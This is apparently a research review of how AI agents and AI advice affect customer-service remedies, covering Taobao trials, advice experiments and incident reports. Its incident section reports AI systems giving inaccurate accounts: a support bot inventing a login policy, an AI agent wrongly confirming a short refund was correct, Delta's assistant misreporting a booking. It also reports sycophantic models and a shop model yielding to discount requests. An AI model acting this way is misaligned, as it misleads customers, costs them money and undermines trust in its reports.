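| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker took over on their own initiative | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points* | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.6 points* | −0.858 |

*Not significant at the usual 5% level.

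The duration figures are approximate because Wang and colleagues read percentages directly from a logarithmic scale. With an exact conversion, chats were about 50% longer after an emotional escalation and about 48% shorter with no escalation.

After technical escalation, customers waited longer, but their ratings and repeat contacts were about the same as if a person had helped them throughout. Escalation can also correct a wrong remedy. In one transcript, a customer had paid 653 yuan for a product but received a refund of only 598. The AI agent replied that it had checked and there was no issue with the refund. The customer kept asking, and a worker took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid the remaining 55 yuan.

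If that customer had given up after the AI agent's reply, the chat would have counted as unescalated, quite possibly with no repeat contact. So the steady rate of repeat contacts among unescalated chats doesn't prove that the AI agent's answers were right. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers rated these chats poorly because of the AI agent's communication style, not because it failed to solve their problems. That is plausible for a question about a payment method, but a customer who believed a wrong answer would leave the same record.

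Weighted by the number of chats, unescalated chats also account for about two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings, while emotional escalations account for less than a fifth. A firm that improved only its handling of angry customers would therefore leave most of the fall unaddressed.

#### Why the comparison exaggerates the failure of late rescues

The experiment randomized which workers had the AI agent, but not which chats escalated. The comparisons in the table therefore depend on how well Wang and colleagues matched the chats. They matched on twelve characteristics, including the topic, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, the customer's history and the worker's past performance. They could not match on what happened later in the chat.

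This matters most for emotional escalations, because they involve customers who became frustrated during the interaction. Suppose that 10% of customers get frustrated whoever serves them, and that frustration lowers their rating by 2 points. Comparing the frustrated customers in one group with customers in the other who began in the same tone, whether or not they became frustrated, would show a gap of 1.8 points even if the AI agent did no harm. The observed gap of 0.928 points probably combines this effect with harm the AI agent did cause.

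For unescalated chats, the bias should be in the opposite direction. The monitoring programs had removed many of the customers who were getting upset, so those who remained should have been easier to please than their matches. They still gave much lower ratings than their matches did, which makes this result the more convincing one.

Workers who took over chats on their own initiative did better than those who waited for an emotional alert. Wang and colleagues attribute this to timing, since these workers stepped in earlier, when customers were only moderately annoyed. But the workers may have chosen chats they thought they could save. A firm could separate the two explanations by randomly varying how soon the monitoring program raises an alert.

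#### Less effort after a late escalation

After taking over, workers did somewhat less in emotional escalations than in technical ones. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about 10 in technical cases. Wang and colleagues used a language model to score what workers wrote and found that workers communicated proactively in 44% of emotional escalations and 57% of technical ones. Workers also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions in emotional cases, but their empathy scores were about the same.

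The paper attributes this to learned helplessness, the tendency to stop trying when effort seems to make no difference. In the Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, co-author Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu says workers put in less effort because they know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around.

The trial recorded what workers wrote but not what they believed, and other explanations are possible. The AI agent may already have asked the obvious questions, or the procedures may have left the worker with nothing more to offer. Workers' smaller share of the whole exchange (43% against 65%), an apparent sign of disengagement, is partly due to the AI agent having already talked for longer.

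Whatever the cause, asking fewer questions while showing no less empathy is a problem when the right remedy depends on a missing fact. The warehouse customer would get a sincere apology, but from someone less likely to ask why the parcel was late.

#### Gains in the chats people handled alone

Workers with the AI agent also did slightly better in chats that didn't involve it. These chats were 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.091 points. Because they made up 94% of all chats, this small rise in ratings offset the larger fall in the other chats, and the average rating across all chats didn't change significantly.

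Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to workers' closer attention to each customer. Taobao's workers handle about three chats at once. Workers with the AI agent switched away from a customer less often and spent about six seconds less per chat on other conversations. Six seconds seems too little to explain higher ratings, though fewer interruptions may matter more than the time.

Pay may have contributed too. According to the paper, workers under the new arrangement could earn a quality bonus on chats they handled alone but were paid by volume for AI-eligible chats. This gave them a financial reason to focus on the chats they handled alone. Pay can't explain why they made less effort after emotional escalations than after technical ones, because the same terms applied to both.

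This result is more relevant to remedies than the rest of the trial, because the chats people handled alone included most after-sales problems. But repeat contacts in these chats didn't fall, so there is no sign that the extra attention solved more problems.

### Advice that workers could ignore

A few months earlier, Taobao had tried a more modest arrangement in which an AI system wrote suggestions for the workers who talked to customers. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 workers with less than a year's experience, who handled about 2.56 million chats. From 23 January to 19 February 2024, roughly half had an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models. It drafted a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution, which the worker could send, edit or ignore.

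These chats all concerned after-sales matters such as returns, refunds, exchanges and repairs, so this trial comes closer to testing remedies than the August trial. Workers used the assistant in 21.5% of chats. About 18% of workers never used it, and 6% used it every time.

Access to the assistant raised the average rating by 0.042 points and cut the time needed to identify the problem by 8.2%, or about three seconds. Using it in every chat instead of none would have raised ratings by an estimated 0.184 points. After 38% of chats, customers came back with the same problem within three days, and neither access to the assistant nor use of it changed that rate.

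Ni and colleagues attribute this difference to Taobao's procedures, which determined what workers could offer and did not change. The assistant helped workers understand the customer and write a better reply, but it gave them no new solutions and no authority to go beyond the rules. In the warehouse case, such an assistant could help a worker refuse the refund more quickly and kindly, which might well raise the rating but would still leave the customer $60 out of pocket.

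Customers also wrote shorter messages and sent fewer pictures when workers used the assistant. Ni and colleagues regard this as a saving of effort, which it probably is for a simple request. But a picture of a torn shirt or a damaged parcel is evidence, and a worker who receives fewer pictures may be deciding with fewer facts. The trial didn't test whether the missing pictures would have changed any decisions.

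#### Losses among the best workers

The effect varied widely between workers. Ni and colleagues divided them into five groups by their ratings before the trial. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.812 points in the lowest-rated group, but in the highest-rated group it lowered ratings by 0.283 points and increased repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points.

Ni and colleagues think the decline occurred because the assistant disrupted the best workers' routine. When these workers used it, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly later in the conversation. Their customers were also more likely to contact Taobao again within ten minutes. Excessive deference is an unlikely cause, because the best workers used the assistant least (in 18% of chats, compared with 39% in the lowest-performing group) and were more sceptical of it.

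The size of these effects is uncertain. Workers tend to do worse after an unusually good month and better after a bad one, with or without an assistant. A comparison with similar workers who lacked the assistant should remove this drift. But the effects for the five groups average about 0.16 points if the insignificant one counts as zero, which is hard to reconcile with an overall effect of 0.042, so some of the drift may remain in the estimates.

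#### Supervising an AI agent or using its advice

The two Taobao trials suggest that customers are happier when a person talks to them and an AI system helps than when the roles are reversed. But the trials differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive, including the kinds of problem and the workers' experience.

*Reactive Oversight vs. Informed Reliance* (Lin, Lan and Fu, 2025) compared two forms of human-AI collaboration in a randomised experiment on a large e-commerce platform. Broadly, people respond to what the AI system does under reactive oversight, and make informed use of it in their own work under informed reliance. Informed reliance produced better service, especially in complex chats, but its advantage was smaller after a sale, when most remedies come, than before one. Language models scored service quality, so the result is better evidence of how good the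 conversations looked than of whether customers received what the firm owed them.

### Complaints about a failure that nobody has fixed

The clearest evidence that better conversation can't replace a remedy comes from an older experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, published in *Management Science* in 2026. The data cover 256,934 conversations from December 2020 to November 2021, according to *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*. The company gave its chat agents access, on different dates, to an AI tool that suggested replies. The tool predates ChatGPT, so its suggestions are little evidence of what a current model would write.

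Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* reports that the 138 agents replied 22% faster with the tool and that their messages became more informative and empathetic. Customers' mood generally improved by the end of the chat, including among people who had come to cancel a subscription, but it barely improved among those with repeat complaints. These customers were writing about operational faults, such as recurring delivery problems, which the agents could describe more sympathetically but couldn't fix.

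When a warehouse keeps mislabelling a customer's parcels, a refund may put right the latest failure, but the customer also needs somebody to fix the labelling. A customer service record that treats each complaint as a separate chat can easily hide the pattern.

Zhang and Narayandas found that when customers had already struggled with a company's chatbot, they tended to suspect that a human agent who replied very quickly was another bot. Slower replies restored some trust and improved the customers' mood. A pause adds nothing to what the agent knows or can offer, so a customer's mood can be a poor measure of the quality of a remedy.

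Agents' adoption rate for the tool's suggestions was 1.8 percentage points lower when the chatbot had failed to understand the customer. The appendices suggest that agents may have trusted the tool less or may have wanted to spare the customer anything that sounded automated, but the data can't separate these explanations. The rate also rose over the day, by about one percentage point for every 20 conversations, perhaps because agents were tired.

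### Refunds decided by an AI system

In the experiments so far, workers either talked to the customer or could take over. In *When AI Decides*, Fang, Wu and colleagues tested an AI system that assessed the evidence and generated the remedy itself. Their randomised experiment included nearly one million customers of a large e-commerce platform. One group was offered partial refunds that let them keep the product, while the other had to return it for a full refund.

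The AI system increased the total paid in refunds but reduced the cost of processing returns. Its customers later bought more, and the platform's profit rose overall. They also showed signs of strategic behaviour, presumably because some had learned that making claims led to refunds. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and it doesn't name the model. Chunhua Wu's *Data-Driven Research on Economic & Market Impacts of Technology* dates an earlier version of the working paper to 2025.

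An invented example shows how partial refunds can cost more in total than full ones. Suppose 100 customers are unhappy with $60 products that the firm can't resell, and each return costs $30 to process. If returns are the only option, 20 customers return the product. If an AI system offers everyone $15 to keep it, 85 accept, 5 return it anyway and 10 do nothing.

| | Returns only | With $15 offers |
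|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 20 × $60 = $1,200 | 85 × $15 + 5 × $60 = $1,575 |
| Processing | 20 × $30 = $600 | 5 × $30 = $150 |
| Total cost | $1,800 | $1,725 |

The firm pays out more and still saves $75. Many customers are better off too, because 70 people who would have received nothing now get $15. But 15 people who would have returned the product for $60 have settled for $15 and a product they didn't want. If the product was faulty, some of them may have given up an entitlement to avoid a trip to the post office. The profit figure is the same whether the $15 was fair compensation for a scratch or let the firm avoid paying $60 it owed.

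The saving would also disappear if just five more customers with nothing wrong claimed $15 each. In the real experiment, the policy remained profitable despite the strategic behaviour, partly because of the later purchases. Whether it would stay profitable for years depends on how quickly customers learn and how well the AI system detects weak claims. The experiment compares the whole policy with ordinary returns, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the AI system's judgement. A fixed offer of $15 to everyone might have produced much of the same gain.

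#### Costs that fall on sellers

A marketplace platform can grant a refund that the seller has to pay for. Fang and colleagues model the platform's return, so a gain in their study doesn't show that sellers gained too.

Chinese platforms have already faced this dispute over full refunds without a return. TechNode's *China's e-commerce giants dial back no-return refunds amid merchant backlash* (2025) reports that Pinduoduo introduced them for perishable goods in 2021 and that they had become standard across the industry by 2023. Merchants complained that platforms paid claims without properly investigating them, and in April 2025 Taobao, JD.com and others began to withdraw the policy. The policy was blunter than the one Fang and colleagues tested, and the merchants' complaint wasn't specifically about AI.

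Taobao had already tightened its rules in August 2024. According to KrASIA's *China's e-commerce industry pushes back on no-return refunds*, Taobao later said it was blocking more than 400,000 "unreasonable" claims a day. That figure doesn't show how many of those claims deserved to be rejected. KrASIA also judged the benefit to platforms marginal at best, which is less favourable than the result of the AI experiment.

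One alternative is to let the seller decide. Jinan Lin, who researches digital platforms at the Wisconsin School of Business, studied a large platform that gave highly rated sellers authority over whether to grant refunds without a return. These sellers rejected opportunistic requests more often and also improved their service. Smaller sellers with good records especially benefited. The drawback was that buyers and sellers negotiated more.

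The platform chose the sellers by their ratings instead of at random, and the study compares the change in their results with the change in other sellers' results over the same period. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because highly rated sellers might have been improving anyway.

Sellers can check their own packing and dispatch, which a central AI system may be unable to do. A seller could discover, for example, that its warehouse mislabelled the parcel. But the seller would also have to pay the $60, so it has a reason not to look very hard. Refusing unfairly could hurt a seller's good rating, but only if the customer finds out. Judging whether the sellers decided well would also require knowing how many honest requests they turned down, because a seller who simply refused more requests of every kind would reject more opportunistic ones too.

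## Experiments on people who follow AI advice

Taobao's workers could ignore their AI assistant, but the trial data don't show what a worker knew that the assistant didn't. Experiments on advice can control what people know by giving them facts the researchers have chosen, then showing only some of them a recommendation. In the warehouse case, the participant would be an employee who has read the log, and the advice would be to refuse the refund because 45 days have passed.

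### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system more weight than it deserves. It produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when the employee refuses the refund despite having read about the label. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. If the firm's software usually marks cases where the firm was at fault but misses this one, the employee may never open the log.

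People also make the opposite error and reject good advice, for instance by paying the $60 after the system has correctly flagged that the customer already received a replacement.

Most of the experiments measure errors of commission and rejections of good advice, because participants receive all the information they will have. The experiments therefore give little evidence about errors of omission, which could easily be more common in customer service, where somebody has to look for information such as the log.

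### The same weight whatever the person knows

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested how people combine an algorithm's advice with their own private information. Participants in an online experiment predicted demand for 20 products and could see the algorithm's prediction for each. Their own information was valuable for some predictions and not for others, so they should have departed from the algorithm's prediction only when they knew something useful. Instead they tended to average their prediction with the algorithm's, giving it much the same weight every time. This increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

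An employee who gives the AI's advice the same weight in every case can make both kinds of mistake. Suppose an AI system suggests a $20 credit for each of two customers, and the employee would give each of them $60. The employee has read the warehouse customer's log, and $60 is right for that customer, but $20 is right for the other because the employee knows nothing extra and is just feeling generous. If the employee splits the difference and gives both customers $40, the warehouse customer gets $20 too little and the other gets $20 too much. The average payment is still right, so a manager who looked only at averages would miss both mistakes.

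Averaging rarely changes a simple choice to pay or refuse when the employee is certain the firm is at fault, so this finding matters most for credits and partial refunds. In a second experiment, telling people what the algorithm took into account cut the error by 25%, which suggests that people misuse advice partly because they don't know what it already covers.

### Radiologists with the patient's history

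In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Besides the X-ray, the radiologists saw an AI system's estimate of how likely each disease was, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, depending on the experimental condition. The radiologists knew that the AI system, a 2019 image classifier called CheXpert, used only the X-ray. The clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs, was therefore available to the radiologists but not to the AI. The researchers treated the average opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer.

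The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer but didn't become more accurate on average. Having the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. AI advice improved radiologists' performance when the system predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent, and worsened it when the system's prediction was uncertain. The advice also helped radiologists who were unsure, but it worsened the performance of those who were confident without it that a disease was absent. About 48% of radiologists did better with the advice than without it.

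Having relevant private information didn't noticeably change how much people deferred to the AI system. Radiologists with the history moved towards its estimate about as much as those without it. The test could have missed a small difference, but the result fits the constant weighting in the demand experiment.

Agarwal and colleagues then modelled how the radiologists combined the evidence. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI system's 0.26, where 1 is full weight, so they generally gave the advice too little weight. They also treated the AI system's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray, so they partly counted the same evidence twice.

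An employee could easily double count the dates in an order record. Suppose the firm is at fault in a quarter of all return requests, but in only a tenth of those that arrive on day 45. If this customer reports a late delivery, the probability of fault rises to about 0.37, using the same figures as before for how often customers report late deliveries. That is above the threshold of 0.20, so the employee should pay. An AI system that has seen only the dates then recommends refusal. This recommendation adds no information, because the employee has already allowed for the dates. But an employee who treats it as new evidence will lower the probability again, to about 0.16, and refuse.

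Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who should handle each case. If missing a disease is serious enough, their best arrangement involves a radiologist in 51% of cases, usually without showing them the AI system's estimate. The AI system decides the other 49% alone. They caution that this result may not hold for generative AI.

Using this arrangement for refunds would create another problem, because it sorts cases by the AI system's own estimate. A system given only the dates may produce a very confident estimate that the warehouse customer should get nothing. The AI system would then handle this customer's case alone, and nobody would read the log.

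### Judges who overruled an algorithm

Bail courts provide the best evidence that people can make decisions worse by overriding an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges also saw facts the algorithm didn't use, such as a description of the charges, the defendant's address and a pretrial officer's comments. They overruled about 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain.

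Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. To deal with this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random. Lenient judges release people whom stricter judges would detain, so their cases help to show how defendants with a given score behave. To separate a judge's skill from leniency, the researchers held the release rate fixed. For a judge who released 83 of every 100 defendants, they could estimate how much misconduct would have followed if the judge had released the 83 with the lowest scores.

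Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to choose their overrides at random.

The 10% of judges who outperformed the algorithm overruled it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups had similar years of experience, though the better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A firm therefore can't identify its best employees just by counting how often they overrule the AI.

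The better and worse judges seem to have differed in how they used private information. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants in other cases. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges emphasised mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

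These mistakes have counterparts in customer service. An employee who catches a fraudster may refuse an honest customer later that day. An employee who overrules the AI system because a customer sounds respectable is also using private information, and Furth-Matzkin's results from Chicago suggest that this can lead to unequal treatment.

The finding applies less well to an employee who has read the log. Judges usually decided before the hearing and rarely questioned the defendant, so they had little chance to discover anything decisive. They were also predicting future behaviour, which no single fact can settle, whereas the employee can establish from the log who caused the delay. An employee who has only a feeling about the customer is in much the same position as the judges.

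A firm would also struggle to run the test used on the judges with its own employees. A court can observe whether a released defendant commits misconduct, but a firm can't find out whether it owed a refund by paying it. The judges' only lawful aim was to release most people while minimising misconduct. Angelova and colleagues warn that their approach is hard to apply where people may pursue several aims, as employees do when deciding on goodwill remedies.

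### Scrutiny, blame and haste

People can follow a recommendation without learning anything from it. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that in Albright's bail study, lenient recommendations made judges more lenient even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. This fits the idea that a recommendation gives judges some protection from blame.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. If employees respond similarly, they will defer more to the AI system when a manager starts inspecting refunds, but their decisions won't necessarily improve.

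There is less evidence on time pressure. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who use an algorithm, cites work by Snyder and colleagues in which people relied on algorithms when they had to decide quickly. The same could plausibly be true of Taobao's workers, who handle three chats at once. But advice doesn't necessarily save time. The radiologists had no time limit, and they took about 4% longer with the AI system's estimates than without them. A firm that introduces an AI adviser and immediately cuts the time allowed per case could make its workers more likely to defer to the AI.

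### Language models as advisers

The demand, radiology and bail studies all used systems that give a number or a short recommendation. Language models also give reasons and can reply to objections.

Among recent experiments, those on benefits advice are the closest to customer remedies. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave chatbot suggestions of varying accuracy to nonprofit caseworkers, who help people apply for programmes such as SNAP, the US food stamp scheme. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that, in a randomised trial, the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the most difficult client scenarios. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues found that it especially helped newer staff. This matches the result at Taobao, where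 the assistant helped the lowest-rated workers most. In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time.

Benefits questions usually have right answers because a programme's rules determine who is eligible, so these results apply better to entitlements than to goodwill. Even with clear rules, models make many mistakes. The best score on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which tests knowledge of SNAP, is about 77%, by Claude Opus 5. A caseworker who accepted all its answers would be wrong about a quarter of the time, though that could still be an improvement for someone new to the job.

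#### Citations that make wrong advice convincing

An experiment with doctors shows that an average gain in accuracy can conceal false reliance on AI advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. After answering each question, the physicians saw the answer from an assistant built on Llama 4 Scout, with the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer and could then change their own.

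Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones. Whether they thought a citation supported the advice made a large difference:

| Situation and good response | At least one citation seemed to support the advice | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, physician wrong at first: switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
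| Advice wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians usually rejected wrong advice that seemed unsupported. Citations were useful evidence, because the assistant was right more often when its sources supported its answer. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, about two-thirds of the physicians who had been right gave up their correct answers.

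The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign convincing citations at random. Physicians already persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to think the source supported it, so the table probably overstates how much the citations themselves changed minds.

The warehouse case is more dangerous in one respect, because checking the source won't reveal the error. A physician who reads a source carefully may notice that it doesn't support the advice. But an AI system that recommends refusal can cite the 30-day policy accurately and still be wrong because it lacks information about the case. Checking the citation will then only make the employee more confident.

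Other kinds of explanation have less predictable effects. Research has produced conflicting findings on whether explanations increase or reduce reliance on AI advice, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). A firm shouldn't assume that asking the system for reasons will make its employees more critical.

### Models that agree with the employee

Employees often reveal their view of a case in how they ask about it. "This customer missed the deadline and now blames us" invites a different reply from "This customer's parcel may have been late." Language models tend to be sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and favour what the user already seems to think.

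Sycophancy could affect remedies directly, because it can make people less willing to put things right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants read about a personal conflict in which most people thought the participant's side was in the wrong. Those who then read a sycophantic AI reply rated themselves as more in the right than those who read a reply that matched the general view. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds, and the effect was about half as large. An employee defending the firm against an angry customer is in a somewhat similar position, though probably with less pride at stake.

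A sycophantic model can also mislead people using only true statements. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule for number sequences. When an AI system gave them examples that fit their current guess, they became more certain of it, even when it was wrong. Randomly chosen sequences that followed the true rule were more useful because some of them contradicted the guess. Similarly, an employee who suspects abuse might ask a model for warning signs in the customer's record. The model could accurately list two earlier returns and a 45-day gap, and the employee would have no reason to check the warehouse.

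The broadest experiment, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), had more reassuring results. Its 1,500 participants were each given ten tasks from a set of 30, including investing, forecasting and sharing money. They first stated which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary AI model, chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without chatting to an AI.

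The ordinary model offered 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings on average, and narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made decisions slightly more accurate in tasks with a right answer. The more sycophantic model had a weaker moderating effect, and its users ended up about as far apart as people who hadn't chatted at all. Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary model's useful information outweighed its flattery. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected the chats to push people further apart.

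This study's findings are compatible with those of the experiments on personal conflicts. The conflict experiments compared a sycophantic reply with a franker one, so they don't show whether people would have judged better without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann included a comparison with no AI, but their tasks didn't involve people defending their own behaviour.

Moderation isn't always an improvement, either. A model that raises neglected considerations will probably help an employee who wants to refuse a customer on a hunch, but moderating the employee's view makes the decision worse if they want to pay because of the log. The participants all received the same description of each task and had little beyond their own preferences to set against the advice, so the experiment can't show how much weight people still give to facts only they know after talking to a model. An employee who tells the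 model about the log may well keep their view, and the model may even strengthen it.

### Goodwill without a right answer

Accuracy is a poor measure of deference when reasonable people would offer different remedies. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) makes this point about personal questions, such as which job to take. These questions have no verifiable answer, so deference can't be judged excessive by checking whether the AI system's advice was wrong. The paper therefore studies how far people involve the system in forming their own judgement.

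A donation is closer to a goodwill credit, since nobody can look up the correct amount for either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking to an AI chatbot or another person, or after receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. The chatbots shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Yet donations didn't differ between the three groups.

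High trust in an adviser is therefore weak evidence of deference. Employees might still follow advice about goodwill because, unlike donors, they have managers who might ask why they disregarded it. Some donors could also have given more and others less, leaving donations equal across groups.

A firm could measure deference without first agreeing on the right remedy, with the radiology study's two-by-two design. It would give employees the warehouse case, include the log entry for half of them, and show half of each group a recommendation to refuse. Suppose that without the recommendation, 20% of employees who have read the log refuse the refund, compared with 80% of those who haven't. The log then lowers the refusal rate by 60 points. If the rates with the recommendation are 50% and 90%, the log lowers it by only 40 points, so the advice has reduced the log's effect by a third. Nobody appears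 to have run this experiment on customer complaints.

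## Incident reports, interviews and surveys

Until somebody runs that experiment, the closest evidence about real complaints comes from customers who publicise their disputes, companies that describe their own failures, and claims handlers. Some of their accounts are detailed enough to suggest whether the decision-maker lacked information, judgement or authority, although outsiders rarely see an AI system's instructions.

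### An invented policy and an ignored one

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that switching between devices logged them out. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that customers who wrote to the company got an email from "Sam" saying this was expected under a new login policy. Sam was a bot, and it had made the policy up. Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Cofounder Michael Truell posted a correction on Reddit, writing "We have no such policy" (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026).

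Truell said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out. Sam presumably had no record of the bug, but it also lacked judgement, because it could have said it didn't know the cause and passed the question on. The invented policy was arguably worse than a plain refusal, since customers who mistake a fault for a rule have no reason to ask for a remedy.

Cursor later began labelling its AI replies, according to Help Scout, which sells customer service software. The label warns customers but doesn't give the bot information about the bug. Help Scout also asks how many customers an invented policy might turn away before anyone at the firm notices. Cursor's users were developers who compared notes on Hacker News and Reddit. Shoppers with late parcels seldom do this. An invented policy can also favour the customer, as when Air Canada's chatbot promised a refund that the airline didn't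 offer.

In *There is no honor fighting with a customer service bot*, Lindsay describes giving her father a bird feeder accessory he already owned. The shop's website allowed returns for a refund within 60 days, but "Sofija" from the shop's support kept refusing to apply this policy, however often Lindsay quoted the page or linked to it. Lindsay believes Sofija was a bot but can't be certain.

If the website was right, Lindsay had an entitlement and had supplied the missing information herself, which suggests poor judgement by Sofija. But the firm may have given Sofija instructions that contradicted the website, and customers could easily cheat an agent that let them overrule its instructions by quoting text. The sensible course was to pass the conflict to someone who could check which version was correct.

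Lindsay also had to return a rental car on the day a ship hit the Brooklyn Bridge and traffic came to a standstill. The company's chatbot made no allowance for this, and she paid a late fee. When Lindsay's cat died, an employee at the insurer Pets Best refunded a month's payment, which she thinks only a person would do. The simulated complaints suggest otherwise, since some models with a goodwill budget usually offered money in their first reply. The rental company may not have given its chatbot the power to waive fees.

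### Refusals after an admitted error

A billing dispute at Anthropic in April 2026 resembles the warehouse case, except that customer support knew about the firm's mistake. Anthropic charged a developer who paid $200 a month for Claude an extra $200.98, although his dashboard showed 86% of his allowance unused. After hours of searching, he traced the charge to the text "HERMES.md" in a note describing a change to his code. The text apparently led Anthropic's system to treat his work as use of an outside tool, which it billed separately.

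MindStudio's *Anthropic's Harness Detection Bug* reports that support acknowledged the bug three times and thanked the customer for finding it, then told him "we are unable to issue compensation for degraded service or technical errors". After the case drew attention online, an Anthropic employee who posts on Hacker News as trq_ promised everyone affected a full refund and credits worth a month's subscription. The employee said the team had been working on the bug since it surfaced, but that support had no way to send such a complex problem to engineering.

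Support had the decisive fact, and the later refunds show that someone at the firm could issue them. The word "unable" suggests a lack of authority, which escalation should have solved. Several Hacker News readers assumed an AI system wrote the refusal. Nobody has confirmed this, and an employee following a strict script could have written the same thing.

In an earlier complaint, *I've been waiting over a month for Anthropic support to respond*, Vecchioni (2026) describes 16 unexpected charges totalling about $180 in early March, when he was out sailing and away from his laptop. Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026) adds that an AI agent answered his detailed email within two minutes and directed him to a refund form in the app. A month later he was still waiting for a reply to the dispute itself. Another customer, replying to trq_, quoted an AI agent that had recorded a $200 charge as unauthorised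 and promised that the team would follow up. The customer says nobody did. Both accounts are one-sided, but in each the AI agent responded promptly and the customer says no person then took up the case.

At Delta, an AI system seems to have caused a booking error that staff then refused to fix. View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026) describes a passenger who asked the airline's AI Concierge in August 2026 to cancel her flight to Los Angeles but keep her flight home. It told her the flight home was still booked, but the refund record she posted shows that Delta had cancelled both flights and returned all 32,400 miles. Staff reportedly told her they couldn't restore the booking and that a one-way ticket would cost almost twice as much.

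View from the Wing blames either the airline for not giving its staff enough authority or an employee for not bothering to escalate. The blog relies on the passenger's posts, and it accepts that the remaining flight might legitimately have cost more on its own. Even if it did, the AI system should have quoted the new price before cancelling anything.

The Delta employees weren't deferring to AI advice, since the AI system's written confirmation supported the passenger. Nobody appears to have documented a 2026 case in which an employee knew the firm was at fault but refused a remedy because an AI system recommended the refusal. Such cases would be hard to spot from outside, because the customer receives only a refusal in the employee's name.

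### A shop that couldn't say no

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in 2025. Customers talked the model into giving them discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all its customers. When an employee pointed this out, the model announced a plan to end the discounts but brought them back within days.

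The model had the information and authority over prices, so the failure was one of judgement. Anthropic suggests that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests.

A later post, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The shopkeeper now had better tools and reported to an AI manager, whose approval it needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager rejected more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many.

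The AI shopkeeper and its AI manager were the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they shared many blind spots. A firm that escalates doubtful refunds from one copy of a model to another may therefore find that the second copy misses the same problems as the first. Anthropic had more success with a procedure that required the shopkeeper to research prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product.

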